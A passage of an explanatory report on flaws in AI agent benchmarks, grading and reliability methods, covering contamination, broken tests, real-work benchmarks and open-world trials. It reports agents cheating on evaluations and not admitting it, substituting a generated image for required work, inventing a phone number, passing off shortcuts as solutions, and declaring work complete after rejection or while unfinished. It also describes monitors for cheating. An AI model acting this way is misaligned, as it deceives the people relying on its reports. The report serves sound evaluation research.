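- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16% of the 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%.

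OpenAI's second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. The tasks come from public software projects, and AI developers train models on that code. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting in training, from the software's release notes.

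Here the two faults made each other worse. A model that had memorized the original fix could pass an unfair test that a good programmer new to the project would fail. A higher score near the top of the ranking could therefore reflect more memorization of the benchmark rather than better programming.

OpenAI's audit is better evidence than METR's merge study about whether the tests are fair. In METR's study, maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch on only one of those tasks, which seems to suggest that the tests rarely reject good patches. But 27 is a small sample, and a maintainer can refuse a patch that works.

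OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. That may partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues' agents gained so little from larger budgets there, since using more tokens doesn't fix an unfair test.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is higher than an agent could get by passing only the sound tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, leaving 482, but the top agent passed about 587, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. About 69 of the broken tasks had tests that mainly checked too little, which makes passing easier. Even if the agent passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. It may have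 worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found some signs that solutions had been seen in training, though fewer than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Blocked websites and broken scaffolds

In Kapoor and colleagues' logs from three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a CAPTCHA, in about 40% of failed tasks. Obstacles may have caused fewer of the failures than that, because an agent can get around an obstacle and then fail for another reason.

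Confusing instructions also lowered scores. The instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, were to return a blank answer if the information couldn't be found, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong. The benchmark's instructions also prohibited guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure enough.

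The same scaffold can have some faults that raise an agent's scores and others that lower them. While closing the leaks that inflated scores on GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that the agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a software component. Fixing only one of these problems would have left the scores inaccurate.

Higher scores from a better scaffold can be mistaken for progress in the models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. The retested models scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so a chart that mixed old and new results would have shown a jump unrelated to the models. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

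These faults can lower a score substantially. When Kapoor and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench results by hand, its score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%. The scores are consistent with 35 passes out of 45 tasks before the check and 43 after it, which would mean that eight of the ten apparent failures were grading errors.

Eight grading errors would have mattered much less for an agent with 25 real failures. As agents improve, errors in the benchmark make up a growing share of their recorded failures. A score that levels off at 80% or 90% may mean that agents have stopped improving, or that errors in the benchmark prevent higher scores.

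### How evaluators find and correct the faults

Reading the logs catches many of these problems, but there are too many for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 of them for shortcuts, broken instructions, obstacles and other behaviour, then checked a sample of the runs it had flagged. This shows how often the flags were false alarms, but not how many problems the model missed, because nobody checked the runs it hadn't flagged.

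AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, but it still treats its cheating rates as minimums. Asking agents to report their own cheating works badly. AISI found that agents didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect whether an agent has taken one. This gives a dependable count for the planted shortcuts, but an agent might instead find one that the testers didn't know about.

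At METR, programs and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check each one before deciding whether to change its score. Setting up the tests, running them and reviewing the runs usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, and a newer model may be out by then.

A benchmark is easier to fix before anyone uses it. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose, drawing on their own experience and on faults that others had reported. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks with complicated grading, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Because the checklist is based on known faults, it will probably miss some new ones.

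Keeping tasks private prevents models from learning the answers in training. Gray Swan does this with its benchmarks, and OpenAI recommends that more evaluators write their own private tasks. But outsiders can't check a private answer key, so errors like those in τ-bench could go unnoticed for longer. Private tasks can also have weak tests. CAISI uses a private version of CVE-Bench, and several models still passed some of its tasks without exploiting the intended flaw.

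Human regrading is the most direct remedy, though people disagree too. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. Regrading can also bias a score if people check only one kind of result. Searching for cheating mainly involves checking passes, so it can only lower the score, while rechecking failures can only raise it.

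A buyer can correct for wrongly passed and wrongly failed tasks by having someone check a random sample of each result. Suppose an agent scores 60%, and the checks show that 10% of the passes should have been failures and 20% of the failures should have been passes. Its real success rate is then about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. With 50 passes and 50 failures checked, that estimate would still be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

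## How well do agents perform on tasks taken from real work?

In November 2026, the best agents completed between 40% and 50% of the tasks in three tests built from real work: freelance projects, professional assignments and changes to software. On the freelance projects, the best score a year earlier was 2.5%. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks and defined success, so a company's own agent may succeed at a different rate.

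Benchmarks draw on real work in several ways. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers and gave agents the same briefs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own jobs. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks adapted from experts' past projects, and a program can grade most of these tasks. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) instead has the agent run a simulated company.

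| | Source of tasks | Judge | Success | Cost information | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | People | A reasonable client would accept the work | Spending caps | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | Experts in the same occupation | At least as good as a professional's work | Estimates for OpenAI's models only | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (October 2025) |
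| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Mostly programs | Full marks | Dollars until recently, now tokens | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) |
| CEO-Bench | Simulated company | The simulator | Cash after 500 days | Cost of each model's best run | $12.6 million, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades agents' code on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. METR's study of maintainers suggests that this standard is much stricter than passing automated tests.

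### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. In one, a freelancer redesigned an engagement ring around a different stone, and another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200. The index excludes physical work, work that involves talking to a client, and work whose results take a long time to appear.

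For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. Anthropic's comparison puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

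The agents also had more money and better tools by July, so better models don't explain all of the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an original spending cap of $30 a project and a July cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A separate agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out.

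The caps put an upper limit on the cost per success. If every run had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost $600 with Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded 8.3% of the time, and about $950 with Fable 5. The true costs were lower, because the researchers chose caps that most runs wouldn't reach. But the agents may not have been much cheaper than a $633 freelancer, even before the cost of checking their work. With the same $150 cap, Fable 5.2's success rate would lower the limit to about $363.

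The benchmark's measure of savings leaves out the cost of failures. For each project, it uses the lower of the agent's cost and the professional's, and counts no saving if the agent fails. Suppose a professional charges $633 for every project, and an agent costs $100 and succeeds on 16% of them. The measure gives an average saving of $85 a project. But a client who tried the agent on every project would also spend an average of $84 a project on failed attempts, and so would save almost nothing. Only a client who knows in advance which projects the agent can do gets the full saving.

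Human judging is slow and expensive, but the AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in July was far too lenient. The researchers had calibrated it on older AI models, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge can detect this substitution only by opening the 3D model.

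The human judges may also be less reliable than their agreement rate suggests. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they were judging agents that almost always failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of reliability now that agents pass about 40% of projects.

### Office work with full instructions

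Patwardhan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval in the same month that the best agent scored 2.5% on the freelance projects. Both tests compare an agent's work with a professional's, so the choice of tasks must explain much of the gap.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from people with an average of 14 years' experience, and experts graded agents on 220 of them. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the finished work is mostly documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar files. Each task comes with everything the agent needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that working out what the task is often takes effort in real jobs, and they found that agents did worse when the instructions left out some context.

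The experts compared the work without being told who had produced it, although a model's style sometimes gave it away. They spent more than an hour on each comparison, but two experts agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) reports that newer scores often come from GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader. Those scores aren't directly comparable with the 47.6%.

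### Projects that a program can grade

Agents' Last Exam is much larger, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, so paying experts to grade every run would be impractical. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks such as "design an RPG game with monsters", which have no checkable answer. Ordinary code grades 93% of the published task types, and a language model grades the rest by answering narrow questions about an image or a report.

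In one task, the agent programs a milling machine to cut a part. If the cutting tool would collide with anything, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the simulated part matches the reference. An agent needs full marks to pass a task, but the researchers also report an average score that gives partial credit.

The public tasks fall into three tiers. Near-Term tasks are the easiest, Full-Spectrum covers every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks. The October 2026 version of the paper gives these pass rates for four of the agents:

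| | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% | $570 |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% | $326 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% | $2,402 |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 20.4% | $87 |

The 2.6% score on the hardest tier represents a single task. Scores on that tier also changed when the researchers revised the paper. In July, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 8.6% on the tier, but its score is now zero.

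Sun and colleagues conclude that spending more doesn't reliably produce better results. Claude Fable 5 cost almost 28 times as much as Composer 2.5 and solved about two more tasks. But this compares different agents, so it doesn't show what would happen if one agent had a larger budget. More time alone would probably not have helped much, because only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. Even if all of those had passed, the average pass rate would have risen by no more than 3.8 points. A larger budget might help more if it were spent on a reviewer, as in the Remote Labor Index.

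The researchers used language models to classify the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause. The agent chose the wrong strategy in 30% of the failures, stopped early or left out part of the work in 17%, and failed for lack of professional knowledge in 25%. Judging by these figures, planning and persistence seem to matter at least as much as domain knowledge, though the paper calls domain knowledge the dominant bottleneck.

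Newer agents do much better. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks on the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but produced more than four times as many output tokens.

Part of the rise comes from the new set of tasks. On the previous leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2% in the same scaffolds. That leaderboard listed estimated costs of $1,340 for Opus 5.5 and $318 for GPT-6 Sol, which passed 32.2% of the tasks. This works out to about $23 per success for Opus 5.5 and less than $7 for GPT-6 Sol. Switching from GPT-6 Sol to Opus 5.5 would cost roughly $115 for each additional task completed. That could be a bargain for a project that takes an expert several days,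 provided someone can tell which results are right.

### Running a company for 500 days

CEO-Bench tests whether an agent can keep making good decisions when the results take weeks to appear. The agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied its customers are, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and sales data. The simulation ends if the company's cash falls below zero.

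Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. But GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190, and Fable 5 did in one of its three. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in every run but lost at least 63% of its money each time.

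A simple set of rules that never calls a language model finished with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought computing capacity according to recent use. The comparison favors the rules, because the researchers tried many versions of them in the simulation and reported the best, while the agents had to learn as they went. Still, it shows that a fairly simple strategy could have beaten every agent.

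The dollar figures aren't very stable. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported results from an earlier version of the study, in which Fable 5 made $47.2 million and GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million. In the revised version, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,260. The result for the simple rules did not change. The finding that agents often go bankrupt is more convincing than any ranking based on their best runs.

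When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested made a profit, so its length isn't the only difficulty.

### Why the scores differ so much

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, although METR found that agents fail more often on software tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but the agents couldn't do. The agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. So the index's longer projects probably don't explain why agents scored so much lower on it than on GDPval. The type of work seems to matter more, and many of the index's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio.

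Agents' scores also vary by field within a single test. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. Snorkel AI lists other benchmarks of professional work whose best scores range from 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets to 46.0% for legal work. These differences are a reason for employers to look for a test in their own field before relying on a general one.

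Strict grading, which gives no partial credit, lowers scores further. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements would average 90% with partial credit, but would meet all ten only 35% of the time. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score is 77.4%, but its pass rate is 45.9%.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks. It gives credit for each part an agent completes and counts a run as a pass if it earns at least 95% of the credit. The best of 17 models, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the time, and the average across models was 6.4%. Runs cost $10.80 on average, so at the average pass rate each success cost about $170. Many agents ran out of time after making progress, and others stopped early, treating unfinished tasks as complete.

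Partly correct work is useful for some tasks but not others. An agent that produces a nearly correct spreadsheet may still save time, because an accountant can finish it. But a milling program that breaks the machine is useless, even if the rest of it is good.

Agents also lose marks on requirements that nobody wrote down. Mazeika and colleagues tried grading freelance work with a checklist for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. GDPval's instructions include most of what matters, which makes its tasks easier than the same work in an office. A test's requirements can also be stricter than the job's, as in ShellBench's restaurant task.

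A score of 50% means something different when agents are compared with professionals. On GDPval, a second professional of equal skill would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Ties also count as successes, so that professional would score slightly above 50%. A score of 47.6% is therefore close to parity with the professional in work quality on these tasks. With a fixed answer key, a perfect expert could score 100%, so 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam leaves far more room for improvement.

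### The case for trials outside benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. A benchmark task needs precise instructions and an automatic test of success. Developers need the same things to train a model by trial and error, so models get a lot of practice on such tasks and may do worse on vaguer ones. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of real work, such as unexpected events and systems the tester doesn't control.

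Spending thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks is too expensive, so benchmark budgets are often too small to show the most an agent can do. An agent may also fail because of a CAPTCHA that a person could clear in seconds, and that failure is little evidence of whether it could do the rest of the job.

These two claims are compatible because a benchmark can overstate how often an agent would succeed in ordinary use and still understate what it could achieve with a large budget and some help. The Remote Labor Index avoids part of the problem by using human judges and realistic briefs, but its agents still work in a controlled environment and never deal with a client.

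Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world. People can step in when something incidental blocks the agent, and researchers study the records of the run instead of relying on a single score. Seventeen researchers formed a group called CRUX to run such trials regularly.

### An app for $25 or $1,000

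In the first CRUX trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with its own virtual Mac and email account.

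An AI agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. The researchers counted two errors. The agent couldn't find login details they had already given it, so a person had to help. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one.

People stepped in four other times, because of Apple's rules or problems with the setup. For example, Apple doesn't let software approve certain security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its screenshots in the App Store has visible formatting errors. The app might have failed a strict benchmark for either fault, but it passed here because the researchers' criterion was publication.

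Building and submitting the app cost about $25, while the whole trial cost about $1,000. Nearly all of the difference came from waiting for Apple's review, which the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes. Over ten days, that came to about 2,900 checks at an average of 34 cents each. At first, the agent reread its long history for each check, which cost $35 an hour and would have come to about $8,400 over the ten days. It then changed its method without being told to and cut the cost to $3 an hour.

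The $25 figure is the better guide to what the work requires, because the $1,000 reflects a careless setup. An ordinary program could have checked the status for almost nothing and called the model only when something changed. Neither figure includes the eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees spent preparing the agent, although someone publishing many apps would pay for that only once.

### A shop run by an agent

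Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have tested how well agents run a business with real customers. In the first phase of their Project Vend, which began in June 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented information and excessive discounts.

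A later phase with newer models did better, making a profit every week according to Anthropic. But journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving everything away. For a third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it chooses the products and hires human staff.

CEO-Bench and the shop test different weaknesses. CEO-Bench's simulated customers follow fixed rules and can't talk an agent into a discount, so a good result there wouldn't show that an agent can cope with people who want to cheat it. Nobody can restart the shop under the same conditions with another model, so its results can't show how often an agent would succeed.

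### What a handful of runs can show

One successful run proves that an agent can do a task, but it is very weak evidence of how often the agent will succeed. After one success in one attempt, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 5%. Three successes in three attempts raise that to 37%. A single failure is equally weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, unless the record shows a cause that would stop it every time.

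In one trial that Kapoor and colleagues survey, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, a huge, complicated program, but users complained that it failed on a standard beginner's program. The trial is good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

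Human help makes it even harder to tell what an agent achieved. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked two coding agents to train a small AI model to work like a general-purpose computer. Both failed when working alone and tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions, but Claude Code succeeded with guidance from people. Its success is evidence of what a person and an agent can do together, not of what agents can do unsupervised.

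Reading the records closely partly makes up for the small number of runs. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the App Store would have missed the made-up phone number. The researchers found it only in a later round of review, and they warn that they may have missed other errors, since records of long runs can fill hundreds of millions of tokens.

A single success matters more to some people than to others. Apple needs to know whether spammers could use agents to flood the App Store, so even a low success rate is alarming. At $25 an attempt, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would cost a spammer $500 per published app, plus the cost of waiting for approval. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

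A software company that wants to leave its releases to an agent needs to know how often the agent succeeds. A hundred attempts would measure the success rate to within about ten percentage points, but Apple's staff would have to review a hundred breathing apps. The attempts would cost $2,500 at the lower price of $25 each, or $100,000 at the higher price of $1,000 each.

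## What makes agents more reliable, and when is an imperfect agent worth using?

Most ways of making an agent more reliable depend on telling its good work from its bad work, and all of them cost money. An agent that still fails sometimes can be worth using if its failures do little harm or if someone catches enough of them.

### Retries level off when the check makes mistakes

The simplest way to make an agent more reliable is to run it again until a verifier accepts the result. Each retry means paying for another run and another check. Most verifiers, including software tests, sometimes pass wrong work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that these errors limit what retries can achieve, even if retries are free.

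Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt has an 80% chance of solving an easy task and a 5% chance of solving a hard one. The agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 6% | 52% |
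| 5 | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| 20 | 65% | 33% | 2% |

An answer that passes on the first attempt has a 12% chance of being wrong, compared with 66% for one that passes on the tenth. The easy tasks are finished after a few attempts, so nearly all the later attempts go to hard tasks, where about two in three passing answers are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts who rechecked mathematics answers that had passed also found more errors among those that had taken more attempts.

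The best number of attempts therefore depends on the cost of a wrong answer. In this example, two attempts are best if a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns. One attempt is best if it costs four times as much, and the agent isn't worth running if it costs eight times as much.

Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits with real models. They generated 200 answers to each HumanEval programming problem, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted answers with a much larger set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited retries couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of its accepted answers were wrong. The models are old, but the same limit applies to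 any agent whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

A verifier can also catch a smaller share of errors when the agent improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to detect. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore measure again how often its verifier passes wrong answers.

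Verifiers can also reject good work. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of software problems in a single run. After an AI verifier filtered the results, only 25.1% of the problems had an accepted fix, because the verifier rejected some good fixes and the agent didn't get a second attempt. The verifier could still be worth using if accepting a bad fix is expensive enough.

### Majority voting

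Voting doesn't require a verifier. The agent answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer, so five votes cost about five times as much as one. Extra votes help when the agent tends to give the correct answer most often, but if it gives a wrong answer more often, they make it more likely to return that wrong answer.

Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a set of mathematics problems. With enough attempts, it answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once, but majority voting chose the correct answer for only about 43%.

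Votes from the same model tend to share mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, ten votes are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that number above 3.3.

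Asking several AI judges to check an answer has the same weakness. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one changed the success rate on those problems by at most 0.3 percentage points. On a set of science questions, where the judges were less likely to make the same mistake, it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

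Voting is also hard to apply to many agent tasks. Two runs rarely produce identical programs or reports, so there may be no most common answer. An airline agent's runs would have to vote on a refund before the agent issued it.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better on very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

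The researchers gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning.

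If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the errors agree on one wrong answer, the chance of getting all s steps right with a lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote has a 0.1% error rate, a million-step run has practically no chance of success without voting. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes at each step raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. A three-vote lead takes only about three model calls per step, and the lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

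Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it.
- They also knew how to divide the task into tiny steps that were all alike and needed no memory of earlier ones.
- Each step had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could count matching votes.
- Errors were mostly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times.

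Few jobs have all of these features. An agent that misreads an airline's refund policy will probably misread it the same way on every vote, and one such error can ruin a long task. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of getting that step right to 23%. Even in the puzzle, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

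Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes someone can find a suitable way to divide the task. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about following instructions reliably than about work that requires planning.

Dividing a task can introduce new errors too. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of a tax task, warns that a wrong classification at the start can bias every later decision and passing work between agents can itself cause failures.

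### Checking at intervals

An agent can also save its progress, check it every few steps and go back to the last good point if the check fails. Checking too often wastes money on checks, while checking too rarely means redoing more work after an error. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the expected cost as

(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

where n is the number of steps, k the number of steps between checks, c the price of a check in model calls and ε the chance of an error at each step.

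They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the error rate was 4.9% per step. If a check costs as much as one model call, the formula gives these costs for a correct chain:

| Check after | Expected cost in model calls |
|---|---|
| Every step | 33.6 |
| Every 4 steps | 24.4 |
| All 16 steps | 37.9 |

Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly, using 16 calls per chain. With a check every four steps, it completed 99 of another 100 correctly, using the equivalent of 25.2 calls per chain. The checks therefore reduced the calls used per correct chain from about 31 to about 25.

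The check in this experiment was a program that could calculate the right answer and never made a mistake. Going back also had no side effects, because undoing a sum affects nothing else. An agent that has already emailed a customer can't unsend the email.

For coding agents, checking only the doubtful steps seems to work better than checking all of them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trained a small model to choose which steps to check and to rank alternatives at those points. Checking 3.43% of steps raised the MiniMax-M2.7 model's success rate from 75.47% to 77.20% and increased the cost by 9%. Each additional success therefore cost about as much as five ordinary runs. Checking every step cost much more and didn't consistently help.

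A check also helps little if most failures come from errors it can't catch. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models an agent that checks the information it receives from earlier steps. Such a check can catch errors in that information but not mistakes the agent makes afterwards. If 1% of an airline agent's flight data is wrong, but the agent mishandles 10% of bookings even when the data is correct, a perfect check of the data prevents less than a tenth of the failures.

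### Does it help when agents check themselves?

Many agents check their own work without being told to, for example by writing a test for their code. In Kapoor and colleagues' logs from three benchmarks, runs in which the agent checked its work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Runs in which the agent fixed an error, such as a failed tool call, were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

These are correlations, and they could arise even if verification had no effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents succeed on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones whether or not they verify their work. If they verify their work on 80% of the easy tasks but only 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because they run out of time, then 78% of the verified runs succeed and 42% of the others do. The verified runs are 86% more likely to succeed.

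Better models may also check more often, and an agent that never finds an answer has nothing to check. The figure for fixing errors has another problem because a run in which the agent fixed an error has already partly succeeded.

Comparing runs of the same agent and model rules out differences between models, but not the other explanations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that such runs tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, but they point out that an agent may keep going when its search is going well.

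An experiment that changes only how agents check their work provides better evidence. In Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, a scoring tool helped agents, but an instruction to verify their answers hardly did. This suggests that agents gain more from new information about their work than from rechecking it.

An agent must also act on what a check finds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent with its own AI reviewer. Shortly after the reviewer rejected the work again, the agent declared its project complete. It still had seven hours before the deadline and more than half of its budget for model calls.

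### Escalating to a stronger model or a person

Escalation saves money because the expensive model or person handles only some of the tasks. If an agent that costs $0.20 per task passes a fifth of its tasks to one that costs $2, the average cost is $0.60 per task.

A stronger model may be most useful on tasks that the weaker one solves only sometimes. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed software failures, with three runs per case. Switching from OpenAI's Luna to the stronger Sol reduced the share of cases solved in some runs but not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the cases that Luna never solved would still have needed other help, such as a person.

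Escalation fails if nobody notices that the agent needs help. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate during each task how much more they would need to spend, and to warn if they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly better at this (correlation about 0.35). The researchers found that training could improve this skill.

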